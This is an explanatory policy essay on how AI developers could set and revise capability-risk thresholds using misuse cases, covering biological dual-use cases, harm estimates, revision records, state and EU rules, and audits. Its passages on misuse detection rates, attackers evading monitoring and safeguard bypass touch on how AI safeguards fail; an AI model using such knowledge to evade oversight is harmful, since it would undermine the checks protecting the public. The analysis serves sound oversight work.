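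The single large loss adds about €350 million to the capital requirement. Ten years later it drops out of the average, and the requirement falls back to €1.47 billion, whether or not the bank has fixed the weakness that caused the loss. A bank that has simply been lucky for ten years needs little more than half the usual capital.

The Basel standard lets national regulators set ILM to 1 for every bank, so that past losses don't affect the capital requirement. The EU, the UK and Australia did this. The EU said it wanted to treat banks equally across member states and to simplify the calculation. Critics of the loss term point out that a bank often improves its controls or leaves a line of business after a large loss, so its requirement can rise while its risk falls.

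Larger EU banks still have to record their operational losses, and supervisors can use these records when examining a bank. AI developers could treat misuse cases the same way. Reviewers would use them to question a rating, but no formula would lower the rating when the cases stopped.

### Biology as the hard case

Drift is hardest to avoid in biology, where a single successful misuse could be catastrophic and there is already little evidence for where to set a threshold. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support either medicine or biological weapons.

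| Research | What Claude did | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, that could make it spread better or evade immunity | Helped edit research documents | Blocked an initial grant application |
| Bird flu viruses and their adaptation to mammals | Helped with study planning, data analysis and editing | Confined the researcher to weak models |
| Immune-evasion genes in orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Drafted a full grant application in about an hour | None; the application focused on weakening the virus |
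| Venom molecules, mainly as possible painkillers | Helped build a catalogue and a system for optimising them | Largely none |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Helped with design work and progress reports | Largely none |

Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm, so none of the five cases is confirmed misuse. Anthropic was suspicious mostly because of the context. For example, the chikungunya work was planned for a military research institute, and the toxin researcher told Claude to describe the toxin vaguely in progress reports.

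All five involved people who hid their locations, but this is weaker evidence of harmful intent than it may seem, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their regions and a researcher with peaceful aims would have to hide too. In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Google reported a much less ambiguous case the same month. According to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026), someone tried to get Gemini to provide a complete guide to making biological weapons. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, had said of his own company's cases that people don't announce such plans like comic-book villains, but the person in Google's case came close to doing so.

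Anthropic argues that openly stated malice often suggests an unsophisticated actor, because a skilled one would present the work as legitimate research. If so, counting only cases with proven intent would itself cause tiers to drift. Most recorded cases would involve amateurs, and the developer would build its biological tiers around them, while cases involving the most capable groups stayed unresolved. Developers should therefore keep ambiguous cases on file, with the reasons for doubt, instead of discarding them or counting them as attacks.

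Companies have found other biological cases. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation in which experts reviewed ChatGPT conversations about making and spreading biological agents. The experts judged some answers accurate and simple enough for someone with only high-school biology to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to US law enforcement. Accurate answers are evidence of what the model can explain, but not of whether the users could have done the laboratory work.

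### What so few cases can show

Five cases that a company selected for being notable cannot give a rate of misuse, and they provide little evidence about whether a threshold is set correctly. Suppose reviewers think there is a 5% chance that a biological threshold is too high. A large developer would probably find some secretive dual-use research in its logs either way, so the reviewers put the chance of finding it at 95% if the threshold is too high and 90% if it isn't. Finding such research then raises their estimate only from 5% to 5.3%. If the developer instead found a trained group making a weapon with the model's help, and the reviewers thought this ten times as likely if the threshold is too high than if it isn't, their estimate would rise from 5% to 34%.

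The cases are more informative about who the users are. Anthropic designed its biological classifier mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons, but these users were working scientists. The bird flu researcher's group probably had the virus samples it needed. A model may help a group like this by supplying the one thing it lacks, which a test of whether a novice can follow a protocol would not measure. The orthopoxvirus case is also direct evidence that a recent model, Opus 5, can draft a research plan with hypotheses, doses and contingency strategies, although Anthropic does not report whether specialists judged the plan sound.

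In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, biosecurity director David Stiefel advises readers not to dismiss Anthropic's findings or overreact to them. That seems right for the biological cases. He also says there is now clear evidence of people trying to misuse AI. That claim fits the cyber cases and Google's report better than the biological cases, because Anthropic left open what the five users in those cases intended.

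Anthropic acted before these cases were resolved. Its tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The results for its newest models were no longer clear, so it released several of them, notably Claude Fable 5, with stronger biological safeguards. People in AI policy have long disagreed about whether this kind of uncertainty is enough to justify restrictions.

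### Whether thresholds should wait for observed harm

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Dawn Song and other researchers called for policy based on scientific evidence and for better research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already allows. They did not ask governments to wait for a disaster. A stricter position is that thresholds should follow observed harm, and there are several good arguments for it.

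People can imagine any number of disasters, so a rule that restricts models because of imagined harm gives power to whoever describes the most frightening one. That may be a company that wants its smaller competitors to face expensive requirements. Evidence of actual harm, or its absence, can show whether a forecast was wrong. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. When OpenAI released it that November, the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

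Restrictions also harm people, though those people are harder to identify. The toxin and venom research in Anthropic's cases might lead to new painkillers, and a classifier strict enough to block it would also block similar work by thousands of other scientists. If dangerous uses develop gradually, companies will have time after the early cases to respond with measures that fit the problem.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make the opposing case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence but argue that too high a standard of proof leads to systematic neglect of some risks. Harms that are easy to measure or have happened before produce evidence sooner than unprecedented ones, so waiting for proof favours inaction on the risks that past cases can't reveal. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more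 evidence to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to document and disclose risks.

A government that waits for evidence that people are using AI to plan weapons development may never see the evidence companies already have. The conversations that OpenAI did not report are an example. According to Herald Business, no US law requires AI companies to disclose queries aimed at planning weapons development.

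Much of the disagreement is about whether the first serious case would leave time to respond. If a gang uses a model to extort several clinics, the developer can usually notice and limit the damage with a new safeguard. But the first case of an engineered virus that spreads between people could itself be the disaster. The GPT-2 example is therefore much better evidence for waiting on harms like spam than on harms like pandemics. It makes sense to base tiers on observed cases where harm is frequent, limited and reversible, and on tests and threat models where it isn't.

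Forecasts that later events could prove wrong would answer part of the sceptics' complaint. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack might occur. However, these predictions can only be checked after an attack. A threshold review would benefit more from predictions about something that should appear before an attack, such as a model passing a certain laboratory-planning test by a certain date.

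### Remedies

Fixed severity anchors keep the threshold for each case tier from rising as the overall set of cases gets worse. A critical case might be one that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in losses, however many other cases are worse. Reviewers' judgement can still shift, and the developer can measure this by mixing old cases into each new batch with the dates removed. If reviewers rated 12 of 20 old cases high or critical in 2026 but only seven of them in 2028, their standard has probably changed. Dollar anchors need adjusting for inflation, and some harms, such as loss of privacy, don't fit a scale of deaths or dollars.

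A fixed baseline is harder to maintain. By 2030, few people will be able to say with confidence what a small criminal group could have done without AI, because hardly any such groups will still be working without it. Developers should record their estimates and evidence now, and let later reviewers correct the estimates openly.

Developers can use scenarios to keep a danger under review when there are no detected cases. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* bases its capability thresholds on the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause it. Under a stricter version of this approach, developers could add a scenario or change its estimated likelihood in response to a new case, but they could never remove one just because there were no cases. To remove it, they would need evidence that something blocks the path, such as a laboratory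 step that models demonstrably can't help with.

A list of scenarios that is hard to shorten can become so long that nobody uses it. To limit this, each new scenario should name the attacker, the steps, the ability the attack would depend on and a test for that ability. The people who write scenarios also tend to imagine slightly larger versions of past attacks. Based on the record-breaking argument, a simple correction is to include in each category at least one scenario ten times as severe as the worst known case.

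The absence of cases should also never lower a model's tier by itself, since some cases may have gone undetected. The Basel formula applies a milder version of this rule by requiring a bank with no losses to hold 54% of the standard capital. However, an overly strict tier could last indefinitely if no other evidence arrived. A developer could avoid this by scheduling a new capability test or controlled trial every two years in categories without cases, and letting a good result lower the tier.

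Capability tests before release are the most important of these remedies because they can reveal a danger before anyone has used it. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* reports that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and concludes that models could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. However, the trial with 153 participants showed a gap between accurate guidance and successful laboratory work.

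Tests can also drift toward past incidents. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a safety process that starts with threat modelling, followed by evaluations, mitigations and monitoring. If the threat models come only from past attacks, the evaluations will have the same gaps. Google DeepMind's earlier cyber tests, which drew on recorded attacks, measured known bottlenecks well but could easily miss a method nobody had tried. A developer could reserve a fifth of its tests for abilities no known attacker has used. In early 2025, one such test might have measured how much of an attack a model could run without instructions, months before the November espionage campaign made the question urgent.

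## Documenting a revision

A developer that moves a threshold should leave a record detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the reasoning and either reach the same answer or find the step they disagree with. Along with the new wording, the record should include the misuse cases, the rule for choosing them, and every number that went into the decision.

Reviewers easily leave out details that everyone on the team already knows, such as which suspected cases they set aside, which version of the grading guide they used, and which baseline they measured uplift against. The version matters because a case that counts as high in one may be critical in the next. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for a model's help with known biological and chemical threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the best AI models of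 2023 as the baseline for novel weapons. The same model could show more uplift against the first baseline than against the second, so nobody can check a claim about uplift without knowing the baseline.

The record should also include any dissent and the options reviewers rejected. Later reviewers can then see where the evidence seemed weak at the time and whether a rejected option would have worked better.

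### A completed record

In the earlier factory example, the threshold for High was at task 4 on a ranked list of hacking tasks, and the developer's current model could solve task 3. Suppose the developer lowered the threshold after detecting three attempts to attack factories. Its record of the change might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old wording | A model is High if it can solve task 4 |
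| New wording | A model is High if it can solve task 3 |
| Cases | Three attempts between 1 October 2025 and 30 September 2026 |
| Rule for including cases | Intent to damage a factory, and an attempt the attackers could not have made without the model. Adopted 1 September 2025. Two suspected cases did not qualify |
| Grading | Guide version 2.3. Two reviewers separately graded all three cases critical, by potential loss |
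| Detection rate | 50%. Investigators found 20 of 40 seeded test accounts, so the range is about 34% to 66% |
| Model and prior | Gamma prior with a shape of 2 and a rate of 1 year; 10% chance of success; $200 million per success |
| Result | 3.33 attempts and $67 million of expected harm a year, against a limit of $60 million |
| Costs and benefits | 53% chance that the true harm is above the limit. If it is, the new threshold avoids $44 million a year. It costs $15 million |
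| Backtest | The previous model could solve task 2, and the developer detected one attempt in its last year. Both wordings place it below High |
| Option rejected | A new classifier alone, which in trials would have prevented only $8 million of the $44 million |
| Dissent | One of five reviewers puts the detection rate at 70%, because real attackers are less careful than the testers |
| Approver | Board safety committee, 2 November 2026 |
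| Next review | 3 May 2027, or earlier if a new test puts the detection rate above two-thirds |

An outsider can update the prior with the three cases and reach the same $67 million. They can also see that the estimate would fall to $53 million, which is under the limit, if one of the three cases didn't qualify, and rise to $93 million if both suspected cases were added. A developer that chose its inclusion rule after seeing these totals could pick whichever answer it preferred, so the rule needs to be dated before the first case.

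The dissenting reviewer's detection rate of 70% would also reverse the result, since it gives 5 / 1.7 = 2.94 attempts a year, or $59 million. That disagreement is the reason for the early-review trigger. The rejected option can also be checked easily. With the classifier running, the lower threshold would still avoid $36 million if the old threshold was wrong. 53% of that is $19 million, which is more than the $15 million cost.

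The backtest is the weakest entry. The three cases that led to the threshold change can't also be used to test it, and one attempt on an older model provides very little evidence. The next review should use cases from after 30 September 2026.

### What to publish and what to withhold

The developer can't publish the whole record. Case files contain personal information about suspects and victims, and even a short description may identify a factory if there were only three attempts. Publishing a case while the police are still investigating could warn the attackers. Details of the detection test are sensitive too, because attackers could copy the methods testers used to avoid detection in the 20 accounts that investigators missed.

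| Part of the record | Public version | Regulator's or auditor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, reasons, approver and review date | In full | In full |
| Cases | Number, kind of target and case tier, after live investigations end | Each case file, without names where possible |
| Detection rate | A single range | Results for each method of attack |
| Model and prior | In full, unless a number reveals a victim's loss | In full |
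| Tests | The abilities they measure | The tasks and the model's answers |
| Dissent | The argument and its effect on the result | The same, with the reviewer's role |

Companies also have less defensible reasons to withhold information, such as embarrassment. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its public Risk Reports for legal, intellectual property, public safety, privacy or other reasons. Anthropic has to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. The same rule would be sensible for threshold records, since readers would at least know which part of the reasoning they can't check.

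### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the most detailed official requirements. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety and security chapter. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily and use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

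A company that follows the chapter must define risk tiers based on what its models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also explain how using the tiers keeps risk acceptable, and include a safety margin that accounts for sources of uncertainty, such as how accurate similar assessments have been. A backtest is an obvious way to measure that accuracy.

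The company must consider serious incidents and near misses when it identifies risks, and information about serious incidents when it estimates how likely and severe those risks are. It must review its whole framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if serious incidents or near misses probably show that the risk from one of its models is unacceptable. The incidents or near misses can involve its own models or similar ones, so a case at another company may be enough to require an early review.

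The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, so a factory attack that the developer stopped with a ban could lead to a review. The review must cover whether the framework is adequate for the risk, but the Code doesn't specify what kind of case should move a tier. If the company changes the framework, it must record how and why in a changelog, with a version number and date. It must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the change.

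Companies also have to monitor their models after release. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as watching public forums and known malware, and collecting information about people who break usage rules. Companies must normally give outside evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, which makes it easier to distinguish a dangerous ability from a failed safeguard.

For each model, the company writes a Model Report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make it unacceptable. The early-review trigger in the factory record describes such conditions for a threshold. A serious incident or near miss can be grounds for updating the report. Even without one, the company must update the report every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

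If a model contributes to a serious incident, the first report is due within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm, including harm to health, property or fundamental rights

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The final report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the company's response and the root cause, including any safeguard that failed or that someone bypassed.

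These reports would help identify a failed safeguard in a threshold review, but they are less useful for judging uplift. The Code's list doesn't include the attackers' prior skill, the model's tier or what would probably have happened without the model. A developer that wants to use its reports this way should add those fields itself. It may also need to keep the files beyond the Code's five-year minimum, because a threshold could easily stay in force longer than that.

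### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must describe how the company defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it responds to critical safety incidents. These are separate requirements, so a company could meet both without using incidents to check its thresholds. The company must review the framework every year and publish changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

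Under California's AI safety law, companies must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Anonymising and aggregating the information protects victims and investigations, but the published figures are unlikely to be detailed enough for outsiders to backtest a company's threshold. Companies must also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes these summaries as confidential.

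California requires its Department of Technology to assess recent developments each year and recommend whether to update certain definitions in the law. This review could change what the law covers, but it doesn't require a company to reconsider its own thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that large developers will have to publish their safety protocols. An amendment in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's, but New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter. According to IRMI, an incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company could provide all four without mentioning the model's tier or any safeguard that failed.

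| Text | First incident report | Do companies have to weigh incidents when they set thresholds? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, through risk assessments and framework reviews |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent public threat | No explicit requirement |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | No explicit requirement |

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

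OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both the company's published framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. Of its three cyber tiers, Tier 3 closely follows the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, and Tier 2 follows the definition of High but adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". If a model helped a large state agency automate an attack, the case would fit the wording of High but perhaps not that of Tier 2. A record therefore has to include the name of the document as well as the tier.

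The Code requires tiers for four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The full version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more, but outsiders have no published manipulation tier to compare with the influence operations OpenAI detects.

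OpenAI says its risk assessments can draw on investigations of serious incidents, and its yearly review of the framework can consider incidents elsewhere in the industry. It also promises to publish a changelog with reasons for any material update within 30 days. The framework doesn't describe a step in which staff compare misuse cases with the wording of a tier, so a reader can't tell how a case would lead to a change.

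### Anthropic's Risk Reports and change log

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. For each type of threat, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether its models have crossed the relevant thresholds. The report must include test results and, where appropriate, other evidence. Misuse cases could count as other evidence, but Anthropic's policy doesn't specifically require them. Separate documents cover catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

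Anthropic's change log helps readers trace the wording of its policy. As of May 2026, Anthropic offered marked-up copies of versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It did not offer one for version 3.0, which dropped cyber operations, so readers had to compare two full documents and follow a link to the general reasons for the rewrite.

The reasons in the log vary a lot in detail. When Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July 2026, it explained the problem in enough detail that a reader can follow the argument and disagree with it. AI progress might stay at a constant pace only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere, and Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold.

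The May 2026 revision of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is much harder to check. A reader can find the date and compare the old and new wording, but the only stated reason is that the new version better tracks the threat. The log includes no cases, harm estimates, rejected options or dissent, so an outsider could not repeat the reasoning.

An older entry is more helpful for backtests. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, but anyone comparing misuse cases with ratings from that period now knows that a weak test could explain a mismatch.

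A one-line reason would probably satisfy the EU Code's requirement to explain why a framework changed, because the Code doesn't say how much evidence the explanation needs. But companies also have to keep records of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. The office could therefore ask for the cases and estimates behind a new threshold even if the public changelog leaves them out.

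## Auditing the calibration

In a calibration audit, an outside auditor checks whether a developer's capability thresholds follow from its evidence. The developer's record of a revision is a good place to start, but the auditor also needs the raw material behind it because the developer chose what to include. No law or company pledge currently requires the whole procedure described here.

### From raw leads to a recomputed estimate

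The auditor first draws a random sample of leads, including those that investigators rejected, because a sample of finished case files would omit the leads the developer chose not to count. Suppose the factory developer's investigators looked into 400 leads on cyber misuse last year, accepted 60 as misuse cases and rejected 340. The auditor reviews 85 of the rejected leads and finds four that meet the developer's own rule for inclusion. At that rate, investigators wrongly rejected about 16 cases (4 / 85 × 340), and the true count is about 76. Because the auditor found only four errors, the number of wrongly rejected cases could be from about 4 to 40.

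Two graders then regrade the accepted cases, using the version of the guide in force at the time. They don't know the original grades, each other's grades, or which cases led to the revision. Hiding the model's tier also helps, since a grader who knows that OpenAI rated a model Critical may take the case more seriously.

Next, the auditor recomputes the harm estimate from the numbers in the record. A different answer means that the developer made an arithmetic mistake or left out an assumption. Undated inputs are a common cause of such discrepancies. Anterola and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute first reported Claude Mythos Preview completing its simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and later in 6 of 10. Their $18 billion estimate for attacks on large companies uses the later figure, and the earlier one would halve it.

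### Varying the priors

The answer may depend on what the developer believed before it saw any cases, even if the arithmetic is right. The factory developer expected two attempts a year and gave this belief as much weight as one year of complete observation. The table shows the results under other priors, with the same three cases and 50% detection rate. The developer's limit is $60 million of expected harm a year, and lowering the threshold costs $15 million a year.

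| Attempts expected per year | Weight of the prior | Expected harm per year | Expected saving from the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the developer's prior) | 1 year | $67m | $23.4m |
| 2 | 6 months | $80m | $32.6m |
| 2 | 2 years | $56m | $14.7m |
| 1 | 1 year | $53m | $14.2m |
| 3 | 1 year | $80m | $33.2m |

Two of the four alternatives reverse the decision, because they put the harm below the limit and the saving below the cost. One of these two has the same average as the developer's prior and differs only in the level of confidence. The assumed 10% chance of success also matters, because any value below 9% would bring the original estimate under the limit. An auditor should report these reversals and ask what evidence the developer had for its choices.

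Anterola and colleagues' conclusion about public access to a model like Mythos Preview is more secure than their conclusion about vetted access. They found that public access would still add about $18 billion of harm a year, far above their $1 billion reference point, even if defenders cancelled out all the added phishing, common malware, email fraud and small-firm ransomware. Their estimate for vetted access is $0.32 billion under their main assumptions, but it would double if cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year instead of $500 billion, and it also depends on their guesses about how well vetting works.

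### Checking the wording and the timing

The auditor also compares each version of the framework word by word with the previous one and checks that the change log records every difference. Small differences matter, such as the reference to "small organizations" that appears in only one of OpenAI's two frameworks.

The timing of a revision can be suspicious as well. Suppose a developer has loosened its thresholds four times in three years, and three of those changes came in the two months before it released a new model. If the two-month periods before releases make up a fifth of the three years, the probability of at least three changes falling in them by chance is about 3%. The timing could still have an innocent explanation, because staff often discover bad wording when they apply it to a new model. To judge whether a change was innocent, the auditor needs to know whether someone proposed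 it before or after seeing the model's test results, and whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic stated in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the model did not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also acknowledged that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave the significant help that the threshold described, and that it would probably revise the wording. It did so in May. The new wording is stricter in one respect, because it lowered the severity of harm needed to reach the threshold, although the dates alone would make an auditor suspicious. The auditor would have to apply both versions to the same model to find out whether the revision as a whole made the threshold easier or harder to cross.

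### Agreement between graders

Suppose the two graders grade the same 100 cases and agree on 70. Each puts 60 cases in the low tier, 30 in medium and 10 in high. If they assigned grades at random in those proportions, they would both choose low 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), medium 9% and high 1%, so they would still agree on about 46 cases.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

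kappa = (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.44

The graders achieved less than half of it. With 100 cases, the 95% interval is about 0.28 to 0.61. For comparison, the two experts who labelled incidents for the RiskNet database reached 0.74.

The next table shows one way the 100 grades could have turned out.

| | Second grader: low | Second grader: medium | Second grader: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First grader: low** | 48 | 9 | 3 |
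| **First grader: medium** | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| **First grader: high** | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Both graders report ten high cases, but they agree on only four of them, so sixteen cases are high according to at least one grader. If the developer's harm estimate counts only high cases and gives each the same loss, it could be 60% below or 60% above the reported figure, depending on how the developer settles the disagreements. If a threshold would change depending on where the estimate falls in that range, the grades do not reliably support it. The developer should rewrite the unclear parts of its guide, have a third person settle the disputed cases, and calculate the harm again.

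Raw agreement can be misleading when most cases are minor. If both graders rated 95 of 100 cases low and five high, they would agree on about 90 by chance, so agreeing on 95 gives a kappa of only 0.47. A random sample of leads will usually be skewed like this. The auditor should therefore add extra serious cases to the sample used to measure agreement, and keep the random sample for estimating how many cases the developer missed.

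The decision to include a case needs its own test. In the factory example, both reviewers graded all three attempts critical, but the result still depended on which attempts qualified for inclusion.

### What outsiders would need to see

Outsiders can repeat some capability tests, but they can't check how much a release condition reduces harm. Anterola and colleagues list most of the evidence an auditor would need to check this. The list should also include total usage, because a count of misuse cases means little without it.

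| Evidence | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Identity-check errors | How many attackers get through vetting |
| Misuse that monitoring misses | Whether the detection rate in the record is realistic |
| Success rate of attempts to get round the safeguards | How much of the model's ability an attacker can use |
| Account compromise | How many attackers use a real customer's account |
| Indirect purchases | How many people get access through someone else |
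| Security of the model's weights | The chance that a thief makes a restricted model available to anyone |
| Total usage, by model and release condition | Misuse per user, and whether it is rising |

Suppose 10,000 people apply for vetted access, 100 of them are attackers, and the identity check wrongly accepts 5% of the attackers. Five attackers get in. If thieves also take over 0.2% of the 9,900 legitimate accounts each year, that adds about 20 more. A developer that reported only its identity-check errors would omit about four-fifths of these cases.

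If 2,000 attackers would have used a public version of the model, and each does the same harm either way, those 25 attackers amount to 1.25% of public exposure. That is within the 1.5% limit that Anterola and colleagues calculate would keep added harm below $1 billion a year. If thieves hijacked 0.3% of the accounts, the figure would rise to about 1.7% and the developer would miss the target. Anterola and colleagues warn that some figures an auditor would need may not be public.

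### Pooling cases across companies

A single company's data can't show whether it finds less misuse than it should. Suppose one company has 50 million users and reports 100 serious cases, while another has 40 million and reports four. The first finds two cases per million users and the second finds 0.1. The second company may have better safeguards or fewer criminals among its customers, or it may not be looking very hard.

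Pooled case files could help distinguish these explanations, because attackers often use several companies' models. If the first company's files show that 30 of its attackers also misused the second company's model, and the second company found only three of them, then the second company detected 10% of this group. Careless attackers are probably over-represented among the 30, so its detection rate across all attackers may be even lower. The companies would need a way to match accounts without revealing customers' identities to each other, such as giving coded identifiers to a trusted third party.

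No common file of misuse cases appears to exist that is detailed enough for an auditor to use.

A government could detect under-reporting by developers if it also took incident reports from people outside the companies. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and allows members of the public to report them too. If the public reported ten confirmed incidents and developers had reported only six of them, the state would know that developers had left out four.

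The Illinois file would contain very little misuse. In most cases, misuse qualifies only if a single incident causes catastrophic harm, which Illinois defines the same way as California's SB 53. A cyberattack must also have happened without meaningful human oversight of the model. The oversight requirement alone would exclude several of the worst cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, because a person directed every step. The state's annual summaries, starting in 2029, will be anonymised and aggregated, and the individual reports are exempt from public records requests. A file of every confirmed break-in carried out with a model's help would be far more useful for checking thresholds.

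### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The annual audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers companies that develop the largest models and have revenue above $500 million a year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that California's and New York's laws have no equivalent requirement.

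The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls. The law requires a framework describing how the developer sets and assesses its thresholds, but it doesn't specify where they should be. A company could therefore pass the audit with a badly placed threshold, provided it had published and followed it.

The engrossed text gives an auditor a few ways to look further. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, and it must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that discarded inconvenient cases and then claimed its new threshold kept the risk low could be in violation, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

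The framework must also describe what triggers an update. If a developer promises to start a review within 30 days of any case that contradicts a model's rating, the auditor can check whether it did. But checking developers against their own promises also gives them a reason to promise as little as possible. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is no more than 0.2% of the revenue of any company the audit requirement covers.

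### California's registry and verification organisations

California has passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires anyone to hire one. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the auditor registration bill became law on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that the law creates a state registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. These standards apply to the auditors themselves, so the registry alone doesn't make threshold setting part of an audit.

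Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on the same day. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating independent verification organisations. These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing assessment methods. Their work could include checking a threshold, but no company has to use them. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also describes the scheme as voluntary. Companies may have an incentive to take part, because a court can consider an audit, though not as conclusive evidence, if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

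An earlier version of SB 813 came closer to an audit of calibration. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the June version, which would have created a commission to write advanced safety standards. These would have covered whether a system's level of risk was appropriate, given its foreseeable misuse and the likelihood and severity of harm. The final law dropped the commission and those standards but keeps working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and these groups could still propose a method for checking thresholds.

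### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Federal arrangements are also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not legally enforceable. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures, so it is unclear whether the accord covers where the company sets its thresholds.

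Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could see rejected cases and early drafts that an annual auditor might miss. But the pledges would cover how thresholds are set only if the evaluators' terms let them examine those files and publish their disagreements.

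Anthropic had proposed fairly strong terms in June, in a plan for legislation that the California committee quotes. Evaluators would read the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the company's risk assessment. They could publish any concerns that didn't reveal trade secrets, including concerns about how the company behaved during the review. The review could therefore cover the judgement behind a threshold, although the proposal doesn't mention regrading misuse cases. Anthropic proposed these terms as a legal requirement, and the September pledges don't necessarily include them.

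### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract may have a reason to be lenient. Illinois and California both prohibit fees that depend on the audit's result, and Illinois also bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. But under the Illinois law, the developer chooses the auditor. Developers may have few auditors to choose from, since Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. Financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers often lack experience with formal audits.

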